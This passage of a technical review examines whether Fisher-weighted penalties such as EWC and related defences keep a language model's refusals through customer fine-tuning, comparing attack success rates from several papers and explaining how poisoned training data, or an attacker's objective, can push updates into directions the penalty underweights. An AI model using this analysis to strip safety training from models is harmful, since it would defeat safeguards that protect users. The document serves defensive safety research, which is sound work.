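| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
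| Openly harmful | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

When all the weights could change, the overlap score was substantially lower for SamSum, random Alpaca and GSM8K than for the bad advice and the openly harmful data. But it failed to predict the harm from the selected Alpaca examples, which damaged the Llama model about as much as bad medical advice did but scored close to the benign sets. This is a serious failure, because a provider most needs a forecast for data that look harmless. GSM8K also fits poorly, since it had low overlap but raised Qwen's harmfulness rating to 3.42.

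Springer and colleagues suggest that noise from the random projection may have hidden the overlap for the selected Alpaca examples. This is plausible because projecting two vectors to 4,096 numbers adds, on average, about 1/4,096 of the product of their squared lengths to their squared overlap. Real overlaps with a cosine below about 1/64 would therefore be hard to detect, and the score would partly reflect how far the weights had moved, regardless of direction.

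With LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harm, even though the Llama model's ratings varied widely, from 1.10 to 4.89. Springer and colleagues suspect that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weight matrices, which would make a Fisher matrix from the original model less relevant. They also argue that treating F as fixed is valid only extremely close to the anchor, and that objection applies to their own score for both kinds of training.

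They present the score as a way to assess risk before deployment using only the fine-tuning data and a precomputed Fisher matrix. But it also requires ΔW, so a developer has to finish fine-tuning first. By then, the developer could instead run a few hundred harmful prompts through the model, which takes fairly little compute.

### Flatter models that still lose their refusals

Guo and colleagues used the Fisher information to study where refusals are sensitive to weight changes, not to predict the damage from each fine-tuning run. They computed an empirical Fisher matrix for each type of weight matrix in each layer, using 100 harmful prompts paired with refusals. In the original model, the largest eigenvalue made up 49 per cent of the sum of the top 64, averaged over layers, compared with 27 per cent for science questions. Refusals therefore depended on fewer directions in weight space than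 scientific knowledge did, which supports part of Springer and colleagues' theory.

Extra refusal training reduced the largest eigenvalues by a factor of about 100 in most layers. If Fisher-weighted distance predicted harm, the retrained model should have been far more robust to updates of the same size. Yet its attack success rate (ASR) reached 59.6 per cent after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, compared with 75.4 per cent for the original model. The updates may have differed in size, and ASR needn't be proportional to the loss, but it's hard to reconcile these figures with a hundredfold difference in sensitivity.

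The model's confidence in refusing probably explains much of the flattening, since the empirical Fisher shrinks a hundredfold when the probability of refusal rises from 90 to 99 per cent. The curvature really is lower near the anchor, but this is weak evidence of what happens further away.

Guo and colleagues support their account with activation patching, which copies a model's internal state at one layer into another model. Copying the safe model's final-layer state into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9 per cent of the difference between its scores for refusing and complying. This is weaker evidence than it seems. Only a normalisation step and the output weights come after that state, so copying it almost completely determines the next-word scores, whatever happened in earlier layers.

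Another experiment used a training method designed to find weights where small changes hardly affect the training loss. For the version of Qwen2.5-7B with the most refusal training, this method reduced the attack success rate after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples from 67.5 to 24.5 per cent. Curvature may therefore matter, but the method flattens the loss on the new task, so this result doesn't test the safety Fisher.

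### Equal distances with different damage

Fisher weighting is of some use if it predicts lost ability better than plain distance does. Models that move similar distances can lose very different amounts of general ability, which *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* calls the "drift paradox". The paper adds that, under fixed training conditions, the new task's loss and general ability tend to follow one curve. Many methods for stabilising training only slow the model's progress along this curve. To keep more general ability at the same new-task loss, the updates must turn towards directions with lower curvature, which Fisher weighting encourages.

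*MixSD* (2026) puts numbers on the difference between size and direction. The paper proposes a way to teach a model new facts using text close to what the model would write itself. To explain why this causes less forgetting, it uses a ratio that compares the sensitivity of the actual update with that of a random one:

$$R=\frac{\delta^\top \hat F\,\delta\,/\,\|\delta\|^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\hat F)/d}$$

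The matrix F̂ is the diagonal empirical Fisher computed from 979 examples of general skills, and d is the number of weights. A random direction gives a value of about 1, and larger values mean the update is concentrated on sensitive weights. The table shows correlations with the loss of general skills, using about 40 checkpoints for each Qwen3 model size.

| Model size | Squared distance | Fisher ratio R |
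|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion weights | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| 4 billion | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| 8 billion | 0.10 | 0.57 |

The direction of an update therefore contained information that its size did not, even with a diagonal Fisher. But the squared correlations show that the ratio explained only 31, 67 and 32 per cent of the variation. The ratio also differs from the EWC quadratic, which multiplies it by the squared distance. The skills were mathematics, coding and general knowledge, so none of these results measure refusals.

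### Distance measured in the outputs

The Fisher information approximates a change in the model's outputs, and a developer can measure that change directly. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared the approximation with the direct measurement while studying why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. They trained a small network to recognise clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones, then trained it further on only the digits. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even digit, so many different networks could solve the task.

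They fitted a quadratic curve to predict the loss of accuracy on clothing from each of several measures.

| Measure | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from the old to the new model | 0.96 |
| KL divergence from the new to the old model | 0.93 |
| Total variation between outputs | 0.80 |
| Fisher-weighted distance | 0.58 |
| Spectral norm of the weight change | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations (Euclidean) | 0.55 |
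| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

Fisher-weighted distance did poorly in this comparison, even though its Fisher values came from old-task inputs. That should have given it an advantage over the output measures, which used only the new digits. It predicted forgetting no better than the spectral norm, which ignores the old task. Shenfeld and colleagues found large weight changes without forgetting, and also forgetting after small changes.

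This R² of 0.58 doesn't necessarily contradict the 0.991 that Batra and colleagues report. Shenfeld and colleagues measured lost accuracy after training that could move the weights a long way, which is harder to predict than a small change in the loss. Using the full Fisher may also have raised Batra and colleagues' R². But the 0.58 shows that a Fisher-weighted distance can be a mediocre predictor even in a small network with no attacker.

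KL divergence predicted forgetting less reliably in language models. The R² fell to 0.71 in Shenfeld and colleagues' language-model experiments. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports that the link between divergence and forgetting did not always hold in its experiments. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), divergence had a moderate positive correlation with forgetting on one collection of documents but often a negative one on a set of biomedical questions. Each comparison used only six runs. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) concludes that output divergence alone doesn't fully predict what a model forgets.

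Work on rare failures offers some positive evidence. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) took six fine-tuned adapters for the same base model and scaled each weight change up and down. The adapters' failure rates differed widely at the same scaling factor, but the six failure-rate curves roughly coincided when plotted against KL divergence, over about four orders of magnitude in the failure rate.

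The choice of prompts may explain some of the disagreement. Divergence on a customer's film reviews needn't reveal anything about harmful requests. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a bound for divergence measured on the old task instead. If responses contain up to T tokens and the score for each response lies in a range of size B, then

$$|\text{change in average score}|\;\le\;B\sqrt{\tfrac{T}{2}\,\bar D_{\text{KL}}}$$

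where D̄ is the average divergence per token on the old model's responses. For refusals scored 0 or 1 and responses of 200 tokens, an average divergence of 0.0001 guarantees that the refusal rate changes by at most 10 percentage points. The guarantee holds however far the weights have moved, but it covers only the kinds of prompt used in the measurement. The paper adds that limiting divergence on the new task prevents forgetting only if the new data are close enough to the old.

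Output divergence can also give an earlier warning than counting refusals, because it starts to rise well before a deterministic model gives its first harmful answer.

### Why a good forecast may not protect

A forecast that works well for ordinary fine-tuning can fail when used as a penalty, because the penalty changes which updates occur. For example, two weights could have true curvatures of 1 and 0.01, and moving either could benefit the new task equally. The Fisher estimate could be correct for the first weight but a hundred times too low for the second, at 0.0001.

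Ordinary training moves both weights by the same amount. If each moves by 0.1, the forecast damage is 0.0050 and the true damage is 0.00505, an error of about 1 per cent. The bad estimate for the second weight hardly matters here because the first weight causes nearly all the damage. If a developer instead allows any update whose forecast damage is at most 0.005, the one that helps the new task most moves the first weight by 0.001 and the second by 10. Its forecast damage is still 0.005, but its true damage is 0.5.

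The same thing happens in models with many weights. For a new-task gradient v, the best update inside Batra and colleagues' ellipsoid is

$$\delta=-\sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{v^\top F^{-1}v}}\;F^{-1}v$$

Multiplying by F⁻¹ enlarges movement wherever F is small. If the estimate of F in some direction is too low, the optimiser moves further in that direction than it would in ordinary training. The forecast could therefore have matched the results on the 30 tasks almost perfectly without being tested in the directions towards which a penalty would push training.

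No hostile intent is needed for this to happen, but a hostile objective makes it worse. When both the true damage and the forecast are quadratic, the damage per unit of forecast is

$$\frac{\delta^\top H\,\delta}{\delta^\top F\,\delta}$$

An attacker wants to maximise this ratio, which in the example is 100 for the second weight and 1 for the first. Training on harmful answers under the penalty already favours changes that reduce refusals while adding little to the penalty, so the attacker doesn't need to know F or calculate the ratio. When the damage isn't quadratic, the attacker can also gain by moving the weights beyond the region where the forecast is accurate. An average error over harmless tasks doesn't limit either effect.

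Deliberately reducing a measure that predicts forgetting can sometimes reduce forgetting, as experiments with KL divergence show. Shenfeld and colleagues constructed labels for the digit task that gave perfect accuracy with the smallest possible divergence from the original model. Supervised training on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning, as their theory predicted. This test used a harmless task and a small network.

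Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had much less effect in *Retaining by Doing*. The balance between learning and forgetting was similar with and without the penalty, except for Llama models trained to follow instructions. Reinforcement learning caused little forgetting even without the penalty, so the penalty had little to prevent. Neither experiment included an objective that rewarded the model for losing the old behaviour.

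## Trials of Fisher-weighted penalties on language-model safety

Alssum and colleagues ran the broadest test of EWC on a language model's refusals, comparing it with five other continual-learning methods. They trained LLaMA2-7B to refuse harmful requests and then fine-tuned it on customer tasks. They tested EWC only on harmless data, but two papers from 2024 tested it on poisoned data.

### EWC on harmless customer data

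The customer tasks were 5,000 grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K), 5,000 film-review sentences (SST2) and 10,000 Python exercises. Every method used LoRA with rank 8 and scaling factor α = 4, with three passes over the data and a peak learning rate of 0.00005. The attack success rate (ASR) is an average over three sets of harmful requests, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge.

Three of the methods also used safety examples during fine-tuning, one for every 20 examples in the customer's data. Each cell gives ASR followed by the score on the customer's task, both in per cent. For mathematics and code, the score is the share of test problems solved at the first attempt.

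| Method | Safety examples in fine-tuning | Mathematics | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | No | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
| EWC | No | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |
| Learning without forgetting (LwF) | No | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 |
| MagMax | No | 16.0 / 22.8 | 2.2 / 90.4 | 9.3 / 14.6 |
| A-GEM | Yes | 0.9 / 22.6 | 1.6 / 95.4 | 0.4 / 20.7 |
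| Dark experience replay (DER) | Yes | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |
| Refresh learning | Yes | 0.2 / 22.0 | 0.2 / 87.3 | 0.0 / 20.1 |

EWC reduced ASR on every task, but the trade-off between safety and task performance varied widely. On mathematics, the model learned almost as much as it did without a penalty but still answered 44.8 per cent of harmful requests. On code, ASR fell by four fifths, but the model solved only 14 of the 164 test problems, compared with 34 after plain fine-tuning. The penalty seems to have been too weak for mathematics and too strong for code.

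The drop in coding ability under EWC was avoidable. A-GEM matched plain fine-tuning on code with an ASR of 0.4 per cent, so LoRA can reach weights that are both safe and good at coding, but training with EWC's approximation of the safety loss didn't reach them. Access to safety examples doesn't fully explain the difference, because LwF used none and still had a far lower ASR than EWC on mathematics.

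A different penalty strength λ might have given EWC a better result. Alssum and colleagues don't report λ or which version of the Fisher information they used, or describe how they applied the penalty to the LoRA matrices. Different versions of the Fisher can need values of λ that are orders of magnitude apart, so these figures show how EWC performed at one unknown setting rather than the best it can do.

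Refresh learning also uses the Fisher information, but not as a penalty. Before each ordinary update, it takes a short "unlearning" step that raises the loss and adds noise, with the largest changes in the directions where the Fisher is small. Refresh learning had the lowest ASR on all three tasks, but it replayed safety examples throughout, which could account for most of that advantage.

### What the other methods preserve under poisoning

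Alssum and colleagues tested only three of the methods (A-GEM, LwF and DER) on poisoned data, choosing those with a low ASR and a good balance between safety and skill. EWC didn't qualify, so they didn't measure how it performs under attack. The results for the other three are still informative because each method preserves something different. The table gives ASR after fine-tuning on mathematics problems mixed with harmful requests and answers.

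| Method | No poison (%) | 10% poison (%) | 20% poison (%) | 30% poison (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 84.8 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 16.6 | not tested | not tested |
| LwF | 2.8 | 2.7 | 55.6 | 59.9 |
| DER | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 4.8 |

A-GEM (average gradient episodic memory) controls the slope of the old loss. At each step it computes the gradient g of the customer's loss and the gradient s of the loss on stored safety examples. If the two conflict, meaning that gᵀs is negative, it removes the conflicting part of g:

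$$g \leftarrow g-\frac{g^\top s}{\|s\|^2}\,s$$

Because A-GEM recomputes s as the weights move, outdated curvature can't explain its failure. The projection keeps the loss on the stored examples from rising above its starting value only for very small steps of plain gradient descent, though Alssum and colleagues say it always does. Optimisers such as Adam rescale each weight's update, which can reintroduce some of the conflict. The projection also protects only the examples used to compute s, which may not represent other harmful requests. Alssum and colleagues attribute the failure to the direct contradiction between refusing and complying, since projection methods are known to struggle when objectives conflict.

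This version of LwF matches outputs by penalising changes in the model's last hidden state on the customer's own data, so it needs no stored safety examples. When that data is poisoned, it includes the harmful requests, so the penalty opposes the harmful answers. Doubling the poison strengthens both the attack and the penalty, which makes the jump from 2.7 to 55.6 per cent hard to explain. Longer exposure may have pushed many refusals past the point where they reverse. The figure at 10 per cent is also questionable, because LwF's ASR in the main results is identical to the decimal with clean and poisoned data on all three tasks, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

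DER stores safety prompts along with the aligned model's raw output scores, z, and penalises any change in those scores:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|f_\theta(x)-z\|^2\big]$$

DER's penalty is also quadratic, but in the current model's outputs, whereas EWC's is quadratic in the weights. Confident refusals don't weaken DER's penalty. In the one-weight model, where w is the log-odds of refusal, if DER stores w = 6 and the new data reward only compliance, training with λ = 1 settles at about w = 5.5, where the model still refuses 99.6 per cent of the time. With the same λ, the EWC penalty based on the exact Fisher lets w fall to −3.7.

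DER needed few stored examples. With 10 per cent of the data poisoned, reducing them from 250 to 50 raised ASR only from 2.3 to 3.5 per cent. But after the mathematics run, the model trained with DER refused 14.4 per cent of harmless requests that looked dangerous, compared with 3.0 per cent for LwF and 1.3 per cent for plain fine-tuning.

Methods without a quadratic penalty can therefore also fail under poisoning. The ASR of A-GEM, which has no quadratic term, rose roughly eighteenfold, while DER, which uses a quadratic penalty, held up well. Whether a method keeps checking the model's responses to harmful requests matters more than whether its penalty is quadratic.

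### Direct tests of EWC on poisoned data

*Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) and *Lisa* (2024), which comes from an overlapping team, are the two papers that tested EWC on poisoned data. Both used it as a baseline for their own defences. They trained LLaMA2-7B to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it with rank-8 LoRA on film reviews mixed with harmful examples. The harmful score is the share of responses to harmful prompts that a moderation model flags as unsafe. Each cell gives the harmful score, then accuracy on the reviews, both in per cent.

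| Harmful share of data (%) | *Vaccine*: plain | *Vaccine*: EWC | *Lisa*: plain | *Lisa*: EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.6 / 94.2 | 50.6 / 88.6 | 34.6 / 95.3 | 38.3 / 45.2 |
| 5 | 52.6 / 94.8 | 50.6 / 87.4 | 49.1 / 95.3 | 41.7 / 13.9 |
| 10 | 55.2 / 94.4 | 50.6 / 86.8 | 51.6 / 95.0 | 41.8 / 11.6 |
| 20 | 60.0 / 94.2 | 50.6 / 80.6 | 52.5 / 95.8 | 46.4 / 8.7 |
| 30 | not tested | not tested | 53.6 / 95.3 | 46.5 / 11.8 |

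In Huang and colleagues' experiments, EWC stopped the harmful score from rising with the amount of poisoned data. This is the best direct evidence that the penalty can resist an attack, but the model was unsafe about half the time even with clean data. Keeping a model near its anchor weights can't make it safer than it was at those weights.

It is also odd that exactly 50.6 per cent, or 253 unsafe responses out of 500, appears in nine settings, including runs with between 500 and 2,500 training examples. The model was changing over these runs, since its accuracy on the reviews varied between 80.6 and 88.6 per cent. Its responses to harmful prompts may have almost stopped changing, but nine identical counts are still surprising.

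EWC did worse on harder tasks. After poisoned training on mathematics problems, EWC gave a harmful score of 51.4 per cent, compared with 68.4 for plain fine-tuning, but the model solved only 5.8 per cent of the test problems instead of 23.4. When the customer's task was to sort news articles into four categories, EWC lowered the harmful score by less than three points and accuracy by more than 22.

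*Lisa* reports much worse results for EWC, but it may have tested a different penalty. The appendix describes the penalty as the squared distance from the aligned weights, with no Fisher weighting. If the code matches that description, the experiment applied the same penalty strength to every weight.

The penalty, whatever its exact form, restrained useful learning more than harmful learning. The aligned model had a harmful score of 33.9 per cent before fine-tuning. With 10 per cent of the fine-tuning data poisoned, the score rose almost half as much with the penalty as it did under plain fine-tuning, but accuracy on the reviews was only 11.6 per cent. Guessing between two labels would score about 50 per cent, so the model was probably not answering with a label. Huang and colleagues show their EWC model replying to a review with a sentence of commentary when the prompt asks for a single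 word.

The defence proposed in *Lisa* also penalises plain distance, but it alternates between training on safety data and training on customer data. With 10 per cent poison, it had a harmful score of 40.2 per cent and an accuracy of 94.8 per cent. A distance penalty can therefore be useful if training continues to include safety examples. In the mathematics tests by Alssum and colleagues, this defence had an ASR of 7.1 per cent with 30 per cent poison, slightly higher than DER's.

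### How much the penalty strength matters

Huang and colleagues also varied λ in a test that combined EWC with their own defence, Vaccine. Vaccine perturbs the model's internal activations during safety training to make refusals harder to remove later. The table gives harmful scores and task accuracy after fine-tuning on poisoned data.

| Training | Film reviews | News articles | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
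| Before fine-tuning | 43.8 / 17.6 | 43.8 / 28.8 | 43.8 / 2.2 |
| Vaccine alone | 48.2 / 93.8 | 47.8 / 89.2 | 69.4 / 20.2 |
| With EWC, λ = 10⁶ | 48.8 / 93.6 | 48.0 / 89.0 | 69.8 / 21.2 |
| With EWC, λ = 10⁹ | 44.6 / 92.2 | 44.8 / 88.0 | 70.0 / 19.4 |
| With EWC, λ = 10¹² | 43.0 / 54.4 | 43.2 / 58.6 | 42.8 / 6.2 |

For film reviews and news articles, λ = 10⁹ removed most of the added harm and lowered accuracy by less than two points. This is EWC's best trade-off in these tests, although an improvement of three or four points on 500 prompts is not much larger than the sampling error. On mathematics, the same λ had no effect. Raising it a thousandfold prevented all of the added harm but also about four fifths of the useful learning. A value between those two may work better, but the experiment didn't test any.

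In these runs, a strong enough penalty blocked the harmful training, although Lu and colleagues expect redundancy to make constraints such as EWC ineffective. The penalty also blocked most of the customer's training. It is not known whether better importance estimates would let the penalty block the harmful training without blocking the customer's.

Values of λ such as 10⁹ are far larger than the numbers in the worked examples, but they make sense if the importances are tiny, as they are for confident answers. Huang and colleagues continued safety training until the loss was about 0.01, which corresponds to a probability of about 99 per cent for a typical correct token. They don't specify which version of the Fisher they used, so readers can't confidently reuse their λ in another implementation.

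The plain fine-tuning and EWC runs also used LoRA differently. For plain fine-tuning, Huang and colleagues merged the safety adapter (the LoRA matrices from refusal training) into the model and trained a fresh adapter on the customer's data. For EWC, they continued training the safety adapter itself, because the penalty needs earlier adapter weights to pull towards. Continuing the same adapter without a penalty gave a harmful score of 58.2 per cent on film reviews, compared with 55.7 for a fresh one. The first figure is the fairer baseline for EWC, and using it makes the benefit of EWC slightly larger than in the main results.

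Neither paper reports results for EWC on wholly harmful data. *Lisa* includes tests with up to 100 per cent harmful examples, but not for EWC. In both papers, the attacker mixes in ordinary harmful examples and doesn't choose data to exploit weights with low importance. There seems to be no published test of synaptic intelligence (SI) against harmful fine-tuning of a language model.

### Later defences that use Fisher weighting

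Papers on more recent methods report better results, but they test the methods mainly on harmless data, and some use "Fisher" for something quite different from the quantity in EWC.

Das, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *AlignGuard-LoRA*, apply a Fisher-weighted penalty to part of each LoRA update. Let P be the projection onto the leading eigenvectors of the Fisher matrix and ΔW the update. Their penalty includes the term

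$$\lambda_A\,\big\|F^{1/2}P\,\Delta W\big\|_F^2$$

The remainder of the update has its own penalty, and further terms discourage overlap between the two parts. Compared with standard LoRA, the method reduced the loss of safe behaviour by up to 50 per cent without lowering task performance. The training data came from standard tests of language understanding, so the result is evidence about accidental damage.

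EWC computes F from the old task, but the formula in *AlignGuard-LoRA* uses the loss on the new task. A large eigenvalue therefore marks a direction that matters for what the customer wants to learn. Das and colleagues defend their choice with an experiment in which small movements along the leading eigenvectors greatly reduced refusals. This could happen if the same directions affect both safety and the new task, as Ponkshe and colleagues found in other models. But then a penalty on those directions should also slow learning of the new task, and the reported scores show little sign of that. The headline result comes from several penalties combined, so it doesn't isolate the effect of Fisher weighting.

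Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, studied guard models, which screen requests before they reach another model. They fine-tuned three of them on 2,000 harmless Alpaca examples using LoRA. Their defence, Fisher-weighted safety subspace regularisation, compares activations on a set of harmful and harmless prompts and penalises changes along directions that separate the two groups.

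| Guard model | Refusal rate, original (%) | After plain fine-tuning (%) | With the penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 85 | 0 | 75 |
| WildGuard | 35 | 5 | 20 |
| LlamaGuard-3 | 5 | 15 | 25 |

These rates come from only 20 harmful prompts, so each prompt is worth five percentage points. They were also measured by searching for refusal phrases, which suits guard models poorly because they label requests. That is probably why the original LlamaGuard-3 gave an "ambiguous" response to 90 per cent of the prompts. A larger test of WildGuard, with another model as judge, is more convincing. Fine-tuning raised WildGuard's ASR from 9.2 to 17.1 per cent, and the penalty brought it down to 3.6 per cent.

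The weights in this penalty are not Fisher information in the usual sense. For each direction u and activation h, the formula is

$$F_u\approx\mathbb{E}\big[(u^\top h)^2\big]$$

This weight measures how active a direction is and contains no gradient, so it can be large even if the direction has no effect on the output. Hossain and colleagues don't report a run with equal weights, which would show whether the weighting helped. Their method also raises λ when the customer's gradient conflicts with the safety gradient. That could help against poisoned data, but they leave adversarial fine-tuning to future work.

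*SafeAnchor* (2026) adapts the idea behind EWC to a model that a developer fine-tunes for one field after another. It finds sensitive LoRA directions from the eigenvectors of a Fisher matrix and keeps new updates orthogonal to them. It updates which directions it protects after each field, which should help when the sensitive directions change. If safety still declines, the method replays safety examples, so a good result could be due as much to replay as to the Fisher matrix.

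The choice of importance score can matter a great deal even when the fine-tuning data is harmless. In their work on rotated weight coordinates, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on mathematics problems and averaged the attack success rate over four kinds of attack. The average was 20.8 per cent after plain fine-tuning, 9.2 per cent when they froze the weights with the largest safety gradients, and 6.9 per cent when they did the same in rotated coordinates. Most of the reduction on this model therefore came without the rotation, and accuracy fell by only about one point.

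By contrast, a method in the same paper that rates the importance of whole neurons did much worse than plain fine-tuning. Its average attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 54.4 per cent, compared with 9.3 per cent. Kim and colleagues chose a separate learning rate for each method, which may explain some of the gap.

### Constraining weights and activations together

In their 2026 work on safety drift, Peng and colleagues argue that a defence should constrain both weights and activations. For a layer with weights W, input activations h and output f(Wh), they approximate the change in output during fine-tuning as

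$$\Delta y\approx f'(W_0h_0)\odot\big(W_0\,\Delta h+\Delta W\,h_0\big)$$

where the subscript 0 marks values from the safe model and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. A limit on ΔW leaves the first term free, since the old weights can still produce a harmful output from changed activations. A limit on Δh for a few chosen prompts leaves the weights free to change the response to other prompts.

For a given prompt, a layer's input changes only if weights in earlier layers change, so a tight enough limit on every weight would also limit changes in the activations. This weakens the argument against constraining only weights, but the argument still applies to methods such as EWC that leave some weights or directions almost free.

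Their defence computes the average outer product of a layer's inputs, E[xxᵀ], on harmful prompts that the model refuses. It then restricts updates to directions where this matrix is close to zero, so the layer's outputs on those prompts hardly change. The matrix, which is one of the two factors in the K-FAC approximation, depends on inputs and not on gradients, so a prompt contributes no less when the model refuses it confidently. The defence also penalises changes in internal features linked to refusal, which it measures on harmful prompts throughout training.

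Peng and colleagues tested the method on film-review data, up to half of which was harmful. With 5 per cent harmful data, the harmful score was 10.5 per cent, compared with 72.7 per cent for plain fine-tuning. With 50 per cent, the scores rose to 30.8 and 82.0 per cent respectively. Accuracy on the reviews stayed at about 94 per cent. Each constraint alone beat most of the competing defences, and the two together did best in every model tested. The comparison didn't include EWC.

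The protection also depended on the learning rate. When Peng and colleagues raised it to 0.0001, the harmful score of their own method reached 68 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for plain fine-tuning. A provider using this defence would still have to keep the learning rate low.
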